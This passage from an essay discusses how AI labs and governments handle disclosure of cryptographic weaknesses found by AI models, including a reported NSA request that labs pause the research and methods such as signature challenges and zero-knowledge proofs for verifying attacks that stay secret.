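Security researchers often delay publishing the weaknesses they find. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a weakness privately to the people who can fix it, and the two sides agree on a date for making it public. The maintainers repair the software and give users time to install the new version before the details appear. Finders usually set a deadline, often 90 days, so that a slow company can't leave its customers uninformed indefinitely.

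How long to wait before publishing a result should depend on how much damage the details could do and who needs them. For this reason, curl's maintainers want serious flaws reported privately and minor ones publicly. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers several weeks' notice of its attack. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, so Anthropic could safely publish the full method, and the news stopped people from adopting a weakened scheme.

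AI makes long delays riskier. If one person finds a flaw by using a widely available model to check a program, someone else can find it the same way a week later and may not report it. Maintainers may therefore need to act faster while also receiving more reports.

A weakness in a widely used cipher is harder to handle than a flaw in one program. A single update can't fix it, because the cipher is built into browsers, bank cards and equipment that may stay in use for decades. Switching to a new cipher also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. And the finding may be a theorem, so a paper that mathematicians want to read could also show attackers how to exploit the weakness.

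### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. The two companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which the companies say pose no immediate threat to the public.

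Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had limited who could see the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the statement.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agrees that labs should disclose such findings carefully, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If a rival is likely to find the same weakness soon, a pause mostly delays the people who would have warned the public. Her argument is weaker if the leading labs are far ahead. Even then, a pause would help only if governments and companies used the time to move to stronger ciphers, which they can't do without some idea of which ones are weak.

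The public also has reason to be wary of leaving the decision to the NSA. The agency protects American government systems, but it also gathers foreign intelligence, so it could benefit if a weakness stays secret. Its silence about the NIST seeds left people suspecting a backdoor for more than two decades.

### Checking a claim that stays secret

Outsiders can check very little from news of a secret weakness, but attackers learn from it that there is something to find. The September rumour led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on a problem it might otherwise have left alone, and reports of weaknesses in encryption could lead an intelligence service to make a similar effort.

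Mistakes are also harder to catch when a result is kept secret. Saarinen could correct the other cryptographers' claim about HAWK within ten days only because it was public. If a confidential report contained a similar error, the few people allowed to read it might not notice, and officials might replace a sound cipher at great expense.

Sometimes a lab can prove that it has an attack without describing it. Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a full attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can check whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. An outsider could create a new key, keep the secret half, and ask the lab to sign a message that only the key's owner should be able to sign. A correct signature would show that the attack works without the lab having to hand over its code.

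This works only for attacks that a computer can finish. If the labs are right that their findings pose no immediate threat, the attacks are probably too slow to run, like the one on weakened AES, and experts would have to check the mathematics. Green suggests that a Lean proof could help, though people would still have to confirm that the statement it proves describes the real cipher.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s, might keep even that proof private. They convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, you could convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't see the difference would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly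 20 times in a row. After enough correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but hasn't learned which ball is which colour.

In principle, a lab could use the same idea to show that it has a valid formal proof that some attack takes at most a stated number of steps. It would still have to name the cipher and the number of steps, which would be useful to an attacker. Converting a long proof into this form could also take a lot of computation.

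A confidential review is simpler, but until the findings are published, outsiders have to trust the reviewers that the threat is as small as the labs say. The Yang–Mills physicists' principle, that whoever holds back a result shouldn't also set the rules, applies equally to a lab or government agency with a secret attack. Independent cryptographers could examine the findings under an agreement that sets a publication date, and someone other than the lab or agency would have to approve any extension.
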